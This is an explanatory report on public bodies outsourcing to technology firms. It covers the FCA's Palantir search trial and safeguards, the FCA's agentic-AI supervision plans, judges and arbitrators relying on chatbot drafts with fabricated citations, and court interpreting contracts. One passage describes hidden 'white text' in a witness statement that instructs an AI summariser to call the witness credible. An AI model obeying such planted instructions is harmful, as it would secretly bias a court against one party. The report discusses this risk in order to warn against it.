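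The FCA depends on firms trusting it with information. Steve Smart, one of its two enforcement directors, told MPs on the Treasury Committee on 24 March that most of its leads on market abuse come from the industry, which had filed almost 4,000 reports of suspicious trades in the previous year (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

### Which data went in

The trial was a proof of concept, a small test of whether a product is worth buying, and used Foundry, Palantir's platform for combining data from separate systems. It was due to last 12 weeks from 30 January 2026 and cost £375,000. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the FCA's tender specified "true enterprise search across all FCA datasets", including tables and free text. The FCA wanted a "federated" layer, which lets staff search several databases together without first merging them. An investigator could then use one search to look for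 a suspected fraudster in complaints, company records and old case files.

Reports conflict on which data Palantir's software would process. The Stack reported that the FCA was giving the company access to all the internal data the regulator uses to investigate financial crime. Reuters' *Britain's FCA defends Palantir contract award before lawmakers* (2026) reported that Palantir would analyse internal data but have no access to regulatory intelligence. At the hearing, Yuan Yang, a Labour MP, cited a Guardian report that the company would work across all the FCA's datasets.

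Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, told Yang that this was wrong and that Palantir would have only the records the FCA loaded into a separate environment under the FCA's control. Yang asked which records those were, and Rusu answered, "all the information that we use to identify financial crime". She agreed that this covered details such as names and addresses, and mentioned more than 20,000 social media sources. She also said Palantir would not have access to the underlying intelligence, because only its platform and software would process it.

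Much of the contradiction disappears if "Palantir" sometimes means the software and sometimes the company's employees. On the FCA's account, the software could process everything the regulator uses to look for financial crime, but Palantir's employees could not read it. The Stack's description was therefore close to what Rusu told MPs. The claim about all datasets matched the FCA's tender but was too broad for the trial.

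Her assurance that no intelligence would be shared is harder to assess. In the same answer, she said that the FCA's systems process more than 53 million "intelligence records" a day. If those records were used in the trial, the FCA was sharing intelligence with a vendor's software, and could deny this only by defining sharing as disclosure to people.

### Why the FCA wanted the software

The FCA had good reasons to want better search. Smart, citing the National Crime Agency, said investment fraud and money laundering, two of the FCA's main concerns, were both increasing. The government also plans to make the FCA responsible for checking money-laundering controls at tens of thousands more firms, including law and accountancy practices. John Glen, a former Treasury minister, said the number would rise from 16,000 to 76,000. The FCA cannot inspect that many firms closely, and Smart said it would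 rely on data to find the riskiest ones. He also argued that the regulator has to be able to test new technology because criminals adopt it fastest.

Rusu gave the example of entity resolution, which means working out whether different records refer to the same person or company. Suppose a consumer complains about "J. Marsh" at an address in Leeds, and a company under investigation has a director called Jonathan Marsh at the same address. Linking the two records could expose a fraud, but it could also put an innocent Jane Marsh under suspicion because she lives with him or rented the flat after he left. Concentrix made this kind of mistake with some tax credit claimants.

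The FCA also stressed that it had chosen Palantir through an open competition. Rusu said there were several bidders and that officials could not influence the scoring. Nikhil Rathi, the chief executive, told MPs that excluding Palantir would have meant a lower-quality trial. This is good evidence that Palantir made the best bid on the FCA's criteria. But when Yang asked whether the FCA had discussed with central government how much public data Palantir already handled, Rusu said this was not part of the procurement process. Such a competition can be fair to every bidder even if nobody considers how much the state already depends on the winner.

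### What each safeguard can prevent

The FCA's first safeguard was Palantir's status as a data processor. Under UK data protection law, a data controller decides why and how an organisation uses personal data, and a data processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. Palantir therefore could not lawfully use the names in the files for its own purposes. If it did, the law would treat it as a controller and hold it liable. The FCA remained answerable to the people in the files. This legal status is useful protection, but it does not physically stop anybody from copying a file. It also applies only to personal data, so the protection of a company's trading secrets depends on section 348 and the contract.

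Ian Phoenix, the FCA's director of data, technology and information, said that the regulator "retains full autonomy over encryption keys". Without the keys, stolen or copied files are unreadable, and the FCA can withdraw the keys at any time. But software generally has to decrypt data to search it, so the keys do little to stop someone who can administer the software while it is running. Whether a Palantir engineer could see a file depended more on the permissions the FCA granted and on whether it logged who used them.

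The FCA kept the data in the UK, which helps British courts and regulators enforce the law. UK hosting alone does not prevent someone abroad from logging in, or a foreign government from pressuring the vendor's parent company. Rusu added that the contract limited the work to staff with Security Check clearance, a British vetting level for people who handle sensitive material. This is a sensible precaution, but it also suggests that some staff would work closely enough with the data to need vetting.

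Yang asked whether Palantir could link the FCA's data with what it holds for other departments. Rusu replied "absolutely not", because the data sat in its own S3 bucket, a separate storage container. Separate storage makes accidental mixing unlikely, and Palantir's other customers could not search the FCA's files. However, somebody with enough access could still export the data deliberately. Ministers could also decide later that the departments should link their data, which would be much easier if they all used the same supplier.

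At the end of the trial, the FCA was to receive confirmation that all the data had been destroyed. If this came only from Palantir, the FCA would be relying on the company's word. The FCA was better placed than most customers because it controlled the environment and could delete the files and encryption keys itself. Deleting the keys would make any encrypted copy left in a backup useless, but it would not affect a decrypted copy that someone had already taken out.

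The FCA also keeps the intellectual property from the trial. Palantir therefore cannot claim to own a method the FCA developed, or charge the FCA for using it elsewhere. But a search built for Foundry may not work on a competitor's platform, so the FCA could have to rebuild its work if it changed supplier.

Yang then asked what independent oversight there would be. Rusu pointed to the FCA's control of the system, the security certifications in the contract and obligations under the Official Secrets Act. When Yang asked whether the audit was in-house, Rusu said yes, the FCA's supplier management teams carried it out. Those teams can notice a missed deadline or an expired certificate, and they may know the system well. But they belong to the FCA, which chose Palantir and would be embarrassed by a leak. HMRC had full access to Concentrix's data but still could not make the firm perform.

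Outsiders such as the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, could intervene after a complaint or a breach. Rusu did not name any outsider who would inspect the trial while it was running. The FCA's rules are stricter for investment firms that outsource important work. These firms must ensure that their auditors and the regulator have effective access to the relevant data.

Jim Dickson, another Labour MP, asked whether the FCA could be certain that Palantir would not keep data for its own use. Rathi replied that the company would be breaking the contract and the law if it did. He would not guarantee that every supplier would obey the law, and said, "No major public body could give you that."

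His honest answer shows which safeguards matter most. Processor status, deletion certificates and ownership clauses work if the vendor keeps its promises or fears getting caught. Encryption and a data store run by the FCA give some protection even against a dishonest vendor. The arrangement was weakest at detection, because no independent person was checking whether Palantir had kept its promises.

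### Would American law reach the files?

Before any MP had mentioned the CLOUD Act, Rusu assured the committee that it "does not apply". Congress passed the law in 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to give American investigators emails that it stored in Ireland. The Act requires communications and remote computing providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data are stored, so keeping files in Britain does not by itself exempt a provider.

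The best argument for Rusu's view is that Palantir never controlled the data, because the FCA ran the environment, held the keys and could shut the company out. An American prosecutor might answer that a company may have control in practice if its engineers can retrieve decrypted data through the software. Nobody can be sure which side would win without knowing exactly what Palantir's staff could do in the system. Rusu's evidence included no legal reasoning beyond the general safeguards.

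S3 is also the name of Amazon's storage service. If Rusu meant that service, a second American company was storing the files, and rejecting Palantir would not have removed that exposure. Encryption helps more against this risk, because a company that holds encrypted data without the keys cannot hand over anything readable.

The Act's limits make the danger smaller than critics sometimes suggest. American investigators need a legal order, which for the contents of communications generally means a judge's warrant. Britain's agreement with the United States under the Act also gives providers a way to challenge some orders that would make them break British law.

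American regulators can often get British evidence by asking for it. Rathi described the FCA as probably the world's most prolific exporter of regulatory data. The CLOUD Act would matter most when the FCA might refuse a request, or when a court forbids the provider to tell its customer about an order for data. The hearing had opened with a question about large oil trades made in the United States shortly before an announcement by President Trump. If the FCA held evidence about trades like these, it would want to decide for itself what to share with Washington.

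Rusu's assurance was therefore too strong. She could have defended a narrower claim, that the safeguards made a successful American order unlikely.

### What Palantir could learn

A vendor can learn a lot from a regulator without keeping any of its data. Suppose the FCA flags any new firm that shares an address with a known fraudster and starts advertising within 60 days. An engineer who helps set up this search learns the rule, and a fraudster who found out about it could evade it by waiting until day 61 to advertise.

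Section 348 is poorly suited to protecting the FCA's detection rules because it covers information the FCA receives about other people, and the FCA devises these rules itself. The regulator therefore has to protect them through the contract, vetting and official secrecy. It can also limit what the vendor learns by testing the software on harmless examples and having its own staff write the sensitive searches. These precautions are particularly important with Palantir because it sells software to private financial firms as well as governments.

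The same risk exists with any outside supplier, and to some extent with the FCA's own employees, who may later work for firms they investigated. It is a stronger reason to control who sees the rules than to reject Palantir in particular.

### Dependence across government

Palantir was already working for the NHS, the Ministry of Defence and 13 police forces when the FCA hired it. Glen, who supported the trial, worried that the company could end up everywhere in government without the state getting a better price for buying so much. He asked what could prevent a monopoly. Rathi called this "a big strategic question" for the whole public sector and hoped global competition would stay strong.

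Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, was an early supporter of Trump, as Reuters noted, and some MPs object to the company for political reasons. The worry about dependence is separate from these objections. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) found that the public sector depended on a few large suppliers, including Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and that the government seemed "worryingly comfortable with this".

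The committee singled out Palantir's growing presence as an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026). It argued that other companies could supply similar software and urged the government to use a 2027 break clause to end its contract with Palantir for the NHS Federated Data Platform, which connects health service data. The government could then build a replacement or find a British supplier.

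In October the government agreed to draw up a strategy against vendor lock-in, with more in-house skill and more open standards, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). The government would not say whether it would use the NHS break clause. Also in October, Palantir settled its legal claim over a £50 million Metropolitan Police contract that the London mayor's policing office had blocked, according to Law360's *Palantir Ends London Mayor Row Over Blocked £50M Deal*.

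A 12-week trial creates little dependence by itself. The FCA could stop at the end without moving years of work to another system, and £375,000 is small next to the police contract. The risk grows if the trial leads to a long contract, because investigators will save their searches in the new system, train on it and eventually abandon the old tools. The best time to agree on how to leave is before signing that contract, while the FCA can still easily choose another bidder.

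### After the trial

The trial's twelve weeks, counted from 30 January, ended on 24 April 2026. It is not publicly clear how well the software performed, whether the FCA received confirmation that the data had been destroyed, or whether Palantir won further work. The FCA had defended the trial as a way to find out what value the company could add. It could publish the results without revealing how it catches criminals, by reporting how many useful links and how many false ones the software found, and how its performance compared with the old tools.

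The Treasury Committee questioned the FCA's leaders again in October, including on the relationship with Palantir, according to Investment Week's *Treasury Committee probes FCA leadership on whistleblower enquiry and Palantir relationship* (2026). MPs also pressed Rathi on a forthcoming review of how the regulator treats whistleblowers. The subjects are related because people who report their employers need to trust the FCA and its suppliers with their identities.

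### Plans for an "agentic regulator"

While MPs were asking about one search tool, the FCA was planning to use AI much more widely. In its work programme for 2026/27, the FCA said it would, after successful tests, start using generative AI to review firms' documents in authorisation, the process of deciding whether a firm may operate, and in supervision. The regulator also planned an internal tool to speed up approvals and promised to keep human decision-making at the core of its actions, according to Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation*.

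In June, Rathi (2026) said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that the FCA was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. The FCA receives about a billion rows of data a day, and Rathi wanted to use agents alongside its supervisors' judgement to tackle market abuse faster.

The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July, recommended that the regulator build and adopt an agentic model of supervision, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reported that other watchdogs are doing the same because they struggle to hire enough staff. A regulator that builds its own agent may still rent the underlying model from an outside company, so this approach does not necessarily end the dependence that worried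 MPs.

By October the FCA was saying it planned to become an "agentic regulator" that would automate more of its supervisory work, use AI to analyse what firms do and intervene sooner when it found a problem, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. The announcement seems to have come in Rusu's (2026) speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. Three days later, in a draft speech for the City of London's annual dinner, Rathi said agents could help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence. Human specialists would keep the difficult judgments, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*.

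The law already protects some of these judgments. Before the FCA formally moves to fine a firm or ban someone from the industry, section 395 of the 2000 Act requires a procedure in which at least one decision-maker was not directly involved in establishing the evidence. An agent that collected the evidence therefore could not approve its own case alone. The person or firm can also take the decision to an independent tribunal.

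The promise is much less clear about routine cases, because someone or something has to decide which cases are difficult. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 alerts about unusual trades, closes 950 and sends 50 to a supervisor. The supervisor makes the difficult judgments, but only on the 50 alerts the agent sends her. If the agent wrongly closes an alert about insider dealing, nobody may appeal, because the investors who lost money may never learn of it. The FCA could check for such errors by having people regularly review a random sample of the closed alerts, and by recording which version of the agent closed them.

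Mistakes could also hurt firms. If the software misreads a small company's application, the company may wait months for permission to trade. In November, the FCA reminded the firms it supervises that when they use AI agents, legal obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The FCA stays responsible for its own agents too, but the 2000 Act generally protects it from paying damages for what it does in carrying out its functions, unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights. A firm harmed by an FCA agent could complain, ask a court to review the decision or sometimes go to the tribunal, but would usually have to bear the loss itself.

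## Judges and arbitrators who use AI to write decisions

The FCA hopes to leave routine cases to AI agents and keep the hard ones for its staff. A court has much less freedom to divide its work this way, because the parties are entitled to the judgment of a particular person. Since 2025, invented quotations and cases in several rulings have revealed that some judges and arbitrators, or their assistants, had used chatbots for drafting or research. Courts have had to decide when this amounts to delegation and what the losing side can do about it.

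### Why judging is hard to hand over

Officials can use a minister's powers under the Carltona principle because the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. Nobody answers for a judge's rulings in that way. Judges are independent, so no government or employer may tell them how to decide. People accept losing partly because they know who heard them, and Canadian courts have a maxim that whoever decides a case must hear it.

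Judges also have to give reasons, and writing them is part of deciding. The Quebec Court of Appeal observed that judges often don't discover that their first impression was wrong until they try to justify it. A judge who has provisionally sided with a landlord may find, while drafting her reasons, that the lease does not support him. If she instead asks a chatbot for a judgment in the landlord's favour, it will write a fluent one, and she may never notice the problem.

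### An award built on five fictitious sources

Both points were central to *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), in which Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award on 22 April. Centre de Santé Osman, a care home that had agreed to take in adults for a public health authority in Montreal, claimed about $1.2 million for a period when it had beds ready but no residents.

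A national agreement gave care homes 90 days to file a written complaint and sent unresolved disputes to one arbitrator, whom the parties chose together from a list of ten. The authority gave Osman a final refusal in November 2021, and the homes' association complained in August 2024. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard the parties for half a day in July 2025 and a month later dismissed the claim because it was filed too late.

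Osman and the association first argued that the 90-day limit unlawfully shortened the three years that Quebec law allows for contract claims. Sheehan rejected this argument because a court may not reopen an arbitrator's reading of the law, even if that reading is wrong. He added that the Court of Appeal had already accepted a similar notice period in a construction contract. Jeanniot may therefore have reached the right answer, and his award would probably have stood if the sources in its footnotes had not been checked.

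The award relied on five authorities of its own, and none appeared to exist. Nobody could find the first, an article attributed to the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand. Three were court judgments with believable names and reference numbers, but each number led to an unrelated case. The fifth was a decision from an arbitration at a Montreal hospital. SOQUIJ, Quebec's legal information service, confirmed that this decision did not exist. A real decision with a similar number concerned a deadline in the Labour Code, whereas the award cited the nonexistent one to support deadlines that parties set by contract.

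The judgment cites no chat log, expert report or admission by the arbitrator. The health authority argued that without an expert, the court should not conclude that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan replied that a civil case requires proof only on the balance of probabilities. Since every authority behind the award's own reasoning was fictitious, he found that Jeanniot had delegated his power and given up his role of reviewing the result.

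That is a strong inference about AI use, because people seldom invent five citations with plausible numbers. It is weaker evidence that AI made the decision. Jeanniot could have made up his mind after the hearing and then asked a chatbot for supporting cases, which would have produced the same footnotes. Sheehan's reasoning largely covers this possibility too. The fictitious cases were central to the award, so checking them might have changed the arbitrator's mind, and the failure to check probably affected the outcome.

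### How far the Quebec ruling goes

Sheehan said that arbitrators may use clerks, research assistants, translators and reliable AI tools, as long as they remain responsible for the drafting. A court might uphold an award with one bad reference on a side issue, because it has to consider how serious the breach was and whether it affected the result.

The authority pointed to cases in which Canada's Federal Court had upheld visa decisions made with Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays applicants' information to immigration officers. Sheehan distinguished them because the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had made the decision. The immigration department also says that Chinook contains no AI and makes no recommendations.

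Paul Daly's commentary *You Couldn’t Make it Up*, published on Administrative Law Matters, treats the ruling as a basic application of the rule against sub-delegation, the same rule under which the London dock board lost for letting its port manager suspend workers. But Daly notes that this was a private arbitration, not a decision under a statute. Jeanniot's authority came from an agreement between the parties, and the court could step in because that agreement was breached. Sheehan left open what would happen on an appeal or in judicial review, where a court might uphold a correct or reasonable decision despite how it was produced.

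The duty to keep deliberations secret supports the rule against delegation, because an arbitrator should not discuss an undecided case with outsiders, but it also hides breaches of that rule. Daly suggests that fictitious citations could justify lifting the secrecy and requiring decision-makers to hand over their prompts. This is sensible, but it would help only people who can already point to an error. Legal research products that draw on real case databases can reduce the number of invented cases, but they are less good at preventing subtler mistakes, such as misstating what a real case decided, so fewer litigants will have evidence like Osman's as the tools improve.

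### Two federal orders that should not have gone out

In the United States, the first prominent cases involved judges' own staff. Two federal judges, Neals (2025) in New Jersey and Wingate (2025) in Mississippi, explained what had happened in letters answering questions from Senator Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

Neals had issued an opinion on 30 June 2025 in a securities lawsuit involving the company CorMedix. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers wrote to him about its mistakes, which Grassley (2025) listed in his own letter. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, included quotations that did not appear in the cases cited, and misstated how some cases had ended.

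Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure. His chambers already banned this, but he had only told staff verbally. Drafts normally went through several rounds of review, including a citation check, but someone had docketed this one by mistake before that review. He withdrew the opinion, put the ban in writing and tightened the review process.

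Wingate's more urgent order, issued on 20 July 2025, temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. According to FedScoop, the two judges' orders between them contained misquotations and named parties who were not in the case. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as what Wingate called a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the case file. He too said that an early draft had gone out without review. He replaced the order after three days, and had at first described the errors as "clerical".

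A second law clerk now has to review every draft in Wingate's chambers before he sees it, and staff print out each cited case and attach it to the final version. Printing the cases is probably the most useful change, because staff will discover that a case does not exist when they try to print it, and because it gives the judge the real text.

However, both judges blamed the release of an unreviewed draft, and more review does not fix that if staff can still file a draft without it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that both judges had signed the rulings, but neither judge explained in his letter how his signature came to be on a document he says was not ready. A rule that the court clerk cannot file an opinion until the judge has personally confirmed the version would address this more directly.

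In both cases, lawyers on the affected side found the mistakes. A party without a lawyer might not have known where to look, and other people might then have relied on the ruling. The ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* quotes Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, as saying that a court can punish lawyers who make such mistakes, but "when judges do it, it becomes the law."

### A judge accused of leaving everything to AI

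T. Matthew Phillips, a litigant in a Nevada family case, sued the state judge, Mari Parlade, for allegedly relying entirely on AI. His evidence was thin because, according to FindLaw, it was that his motions contained a phrase the court required, but not in capital letters, and he took the judge's failure to notice it as proof that software had read them.

Judges in the United States have absolute immunity from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even when they act maliciously or exceed their authority, so that they can decide cases without fear that every loser will sue. The immunity does not cover acts that are not judicial in nature or acts in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. Phillips tried to use both exceptions, arguing that a ruling without any human thought was not a judicial act, and that a judge who delegated all her decision-making had no jurisdiction left.

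The federal court dismissed the case on 12 August 2026. Berman (2026) explains in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* that the court's test for immunity considers whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute concerned a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealings with the judge in her official role. Issuing a ruling easily met this test. Berman adds that no fact in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI at all.

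In the Australian tax case *Pintarich*, the judges found that there was no decision because no officer had reached a conclusion. The Nevada court did not need to consider the judge's thinking, because immunity depends on the type of act. It held that a litigant cannot sue her for letting AI decide, but it did not hold that doing so is lawful, and other remedies remain available.

The main remedy is an appeal. A Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce ruling after finding that the trial judge's order relied on fake case law, the ABA Journal reported. In Wingate's Mississippi case, a federal appeals court vacated a later injunction on 22 October 2026, 15 months after the faulty order, and ordered the lower court to give the case to another judge (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). Appeals are also expensive, and an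 appeals court normally examines the ruling itself, so it has little cause to ask who wrote the reasons if they are sound and the citations are real.

Judges can be disciplined for conduct that an appeal would not address. apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Spain's judicial council opened proceedings against a judge who had allegedly uploaded a case file to ChatGPT, had it draft the judgment and forgotten to delete his questions. In the United States, anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge, but the chief judge may dismiss it if it directly concerns the merits of a ruling. A complaint that a judge had let software decide would therefore have to be framed around the judge's conduct. Discipline would not give the complainant a new decision.

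### What courts allow their judges to do

Most court systems with written rules on AI prohibit judges from delegating decisions to it. The Canadian Judicial Council, for example, says that no judge may delegate decision-making authority to an assistant or a computer program, however capable. The rules differ much more on what counts as mere help and on whether anyone has to record that help.

Federal judges in the United States have had interim guidance on AI since 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order. A letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes the guidance as general suggestions that leave room for experiments. Under the guidance, users should verify everything an AI tool produces and consider whether to disclose its use. Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training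 Lags* (2026).

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies in England and Wales, allows judges to use AI to summarise long texts, but they must always read the underlying documents. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, or for legal research that the judge cannot verify independently. Judges generally do not have to tell the parties that they used AI, because they are not required to describe their preparatory work.

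The English guidance also warns of "white text", instructions hidden in a document that a computer can detect but a human reader cannot. A litigant could hide a line in a witness statement instructing any AI system to describe the witness as credible. A judge who read only the AI summary might then be influenced by one side's hidden instruction. That is a far more direct threat to judicial independence than anything the software's vendor is likely to do.

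*Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) reports that the District of Columbia's courts ban users from delegating decisions to AI, but that a guide for support staff permits AI for legal research and even for predicting case outcomes and the risk that someone will reoffend. New York's courts restrict judges and staff to approved tools, require training and have tested Microsoft's Copilot Chat with more than 200 of them, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts Issues Inaugural Annual Report* (2026). The advisory committee wants strict limits on AI that helps with bail and sentencing.

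*Appendix C*, by the Victorian Law Reform Commission in Australia, compares court guidelines from around the world, including two systems that create evidence of AI use. Colombia requires judges and staff to disclose whether they used AI in a decision, which tool they used and how. The High Court of Kerala, in India, bans AI for decisions and legal reasoning, and tells courts to record every other use and how a person checked the result. The appendix also lists a charter from the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, a Council of Europe body. The charter groups AI uses, from those that courts should encourage to those that call for "extreme reservations".

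| Court system | Forbids or discourages | Allows or requires |
|---|---|---|
| US federal courts (interim) | Delegating decisions to AI | Experiments with AI, if users verify the output |
| England and Wales | Unverifiable legal research, legal analysis | Summaries, if the judge reads the documents |
| District of Columbia | Delegating decisions to AI | Legal research, document review, outcome prediction |
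| New York | Tools the courts have not approved | Approved tools, with training |
| Colombia | Undisclosed use in decisions | A statement of which tool and how |
| Kerala | AI for decisions or legal reasoning | A record of each use and each human check |

A ban on delegation is difficult to enforce without records like Colombia's or Kerala's. The English position is reasonable because a judge who disclosed every tool might face a challenge to every judgment. A private log of AI use would avoid most of those challenges. The court could keep it with the case file and release it only if a party showed some sign that the judge had not made the decision.

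### How many judges use AI

The best figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a late-2025 survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 responded. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30%. Only two judges said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, and two said they used it to "make decisions", without explaining what that meant.

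These numbers probably understate AI use by now, since the survey is a year old and only about a fifth of those invited replied. Some judges also seem unsure whether they use AI. Fifteen who said they did not use it in their work had reported using specific AI tools in an earlier answer. Several did not know what their staff were doing with AI. One described a law clerk who, out of curiosity, had asked an AI tool to write a memo on a question she had already researched. Ten of the 11 cases the memo cited were fake.

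About a third of the judges let their staff use AI, 20.4% formally banned it, 17.6% discouraged it and 24.1% had no official policy. A formal ban does not guarantee compliance, as Neals found. Training might be more effective, but 45.5% said that court administrators had not offered any and another 15.7% were not sure. Three-quarters of those offered training attended, so lack of interest is not the main obstacle. In June 2026 the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that it knew of no state court system that specifically required AI training for judges, although New York's policy appears to require it.

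### Is a chatbot just another law clerk?

American law clerks, who are usually recent graduates, research the law and often write the first draft of an opinion, which the judge then edits and signs. Some argue that if this is acceptable, so is a chatbot's draft that the judge checks just as carefully. The comparison is useful because it places responsibility on the judge. A judge who signs a draft unread has delegated the decision, whether a clerk or a chatbot wrote it, and the Canadian rule covers both assistants and programs.

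But clerks differ from chatbots in ways that matter to a judge checking a draft. The judge chooses the clerk, who owes the judge confidentiality and can lose the job for carelessness. A clerk can show the judge where a quotation came from, but a chatbot's explanation of its own output is as unreliable here as in rulemaking. In the ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame for 2 federal judges error-filled withdrawn*, former federal judge Shira Scheindlin said she had never heard of a judge or clerk making up a case. Judges have learned to check clerks' drafts for weak reasoning or missed precedents, and may not expect a perfectly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist.

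A clerk also works for one judge, whereas a single model may draft for hundreds of judges and for the lawyers appearing before them. If the model tends to underrate a certain kind of evidence, that bias could affect many cases at once, and an appeals judge using the same model might not notice it.

A more radical objection is that letting an AI tool influence a decision already amounts to delegating it, even if the judge reads every word of the draft. Deciding which facts matter is a large part of judging, and a tool that reduces a 300-page eviction file to two pages has already selected facts for the judge. If it leaves out the tenant's letter about a broken boiler, the judge may decide freely and conscientiously without knowing about the problem. People also tend to stick close to a draft they are given. On this view, a ban on delegating the final decision protects only the last and least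 important step.

Influence alone does not amount to delegation. Lawyers' briefs, clerks' summaries and colleagues' advice all influence judges, so if all influence counted as delegation, every judge would be delegating. Sheehan distinguished the two by whether the judge controlled the drafting. That test is workable because a court can at least look for signs that the judge reviewed the reasons.

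But the parties cannot respond to a summary they never see, as they can to a brief. A judge can reduce this problem by reading the main documents first, as the English guidance requires, and by noting a provisional view before asking for a draft. She could also show the summary to both sides and invite corrections. The tenant would quickly notice that it left out the boiler, and the judge would not have to reveal which way she was leaning.

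## Interpreters, hearing lists and transcripts in the courts of England and Wales

Even when the judge has read every document, a hearing can still be unfair if the defendant cannot follow it, and practically secret if no reporter knows it is taking place. The courts of England and Wales get interpreters and written transcripts from outside firms, and for five years one small company was journalists' best source of information about the magistrates' courts. Section 1 of the Courts Act 2003 requires the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, to run an efficient and effective system to support them. HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), an agency of the Ministry of Justice, runs that system day to day, and HMCTS (2026) counted more than 3.2 million hearings in 2025–26.

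### The interpreting contract

The European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone charged with a crime the right to a free interpreter if they cannot understand or speak the language of the court. Before 2012, courts mostly booked freelance interpreters themselves, often from a national register. The Ministry of Justice wanted a cheaper and simpler arrangement, and in 2011 it chose one company, Applied Language Solutions, to supply interpreters to the whole justice system. Capita, a much larger outsourcing firm, bought the company that December, and the national service began on 30 January 2012.

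The contract required the company to fill 98% of bookings, but at first it filled 58%. The Public Accounts Committee reported in December 2012 that the company had only 280 interpreters ready when the service opened, although the ministry had been told the service needed 1,200. Many experienced interpreters refused to work for the new rates of pay. The committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, said that delayed, postponed and abandoned trials had risen sharply and that courts had kept people in custody solely because no interpreter was available.

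The ministry gave the company a contract worth about £42 million a year, although a credit report had advised against giving it one worth more than £1 million. By the time of the committee's report, the ministry had penalised the company only £2,200.

Performance improved and the ministry saved money, but the company was still missing the 98% target when the National Audit Office returned to the contract in January 2014. Judges also tried to make the company pay for hearings it had wasted. One Crown Court judge ordered it to pay £23.25 after an interpreter failed to appear. The Court of Appeal quashed the order in 2013 because a single missed booking was not serious misconduct, but it left open the possibility that repeated failures could justify such an order. Two years later Sir James Munby, the head of the family courts, ordered Capita to pay costs after its interpreters had missed seven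 hearings in one case about the future of two children. Costs orders help people who paid lawyers to attend, but do little for a defendant who has spent extra weeks in custody because of the delay.

The booking target also measured only whether someone came, so an interpreter who arrived on time but mistranslated half the evidence counted as a success. When the ministry replaced the contract in 2016, thebigword took over most of the bookings, and the ministry hired a separate provider to assess quality. The House of Lords Public Services Committee still concluded in *Lost in translation?* (2025) that court interpreting was inefficient and ineffective and posed a significant risk to the administration of justice. The committee heard very different accounts of the service from the government and from the people who worked in it.

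Nobody in a courtroom is well placed to notice a bad interpreter, because the judge and lawyers usually don't speak the witness's language and the witness doesn't understand the English version. The ministry focused on the fill rate, the share of interpreter requests that were filled, because it was easy to collect. But the right to an interpreter is of little use if the interpreting is wrong.

### A searchable view of the magistrates' courts

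Courts normally sit in public, and the press may report what happens there. This common law principle is called open justice. In the lecture *Open Justice*, Nicklin (2025), a High Court judge who chairs the judiciary's board on the subject, asked whether justice that nobody sees can truly be said to have been done.

Most court days pass without a reporter in the building, according to the investigative journalist Parsonson (2026) in *What are they trying to hide?* Reporters who cannot attend depend on paperwork that is hard to get. Parsonson needed five months and help from *The Times*'s lawyers and an outside barrister to obtain a 50-word statement of why a court had convicted a man who later became an MP.

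HMCTS sends journalists lists of coming hearings and registers of results from magistrates' courts, which handle most criminal cases. In 2020 it agreed to a pilot in which Courtsdesk, a company founded by the journalist Enda Leahy, would turn these documents into a national news feed. HMCTS's *Pilot arrangements for sharing magistrates' courts infomation* (2020) records that the Lord Chancellor approved the pilot under the Criminal Procedure Rules. One of the pilot's stated purposes was to identify data protection issues that might arise from using the lists and registers in this way, and a problem of this kind later ended it.

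Courtsdesk linked each case's hearings across courts, so a reporter could search for a defendant or a type of offence. *The Times* used the data to show that violent criminals had gone months without properly fitted electronic tags. *Between a Rock and a Hard Case* (Leahy, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 journalists from 39 media organisations used the service and that its archive grew to 4.8 million records. The archive included 261,525 cases with reporting restrictions, and a journalist who misses a restriction may break the law.

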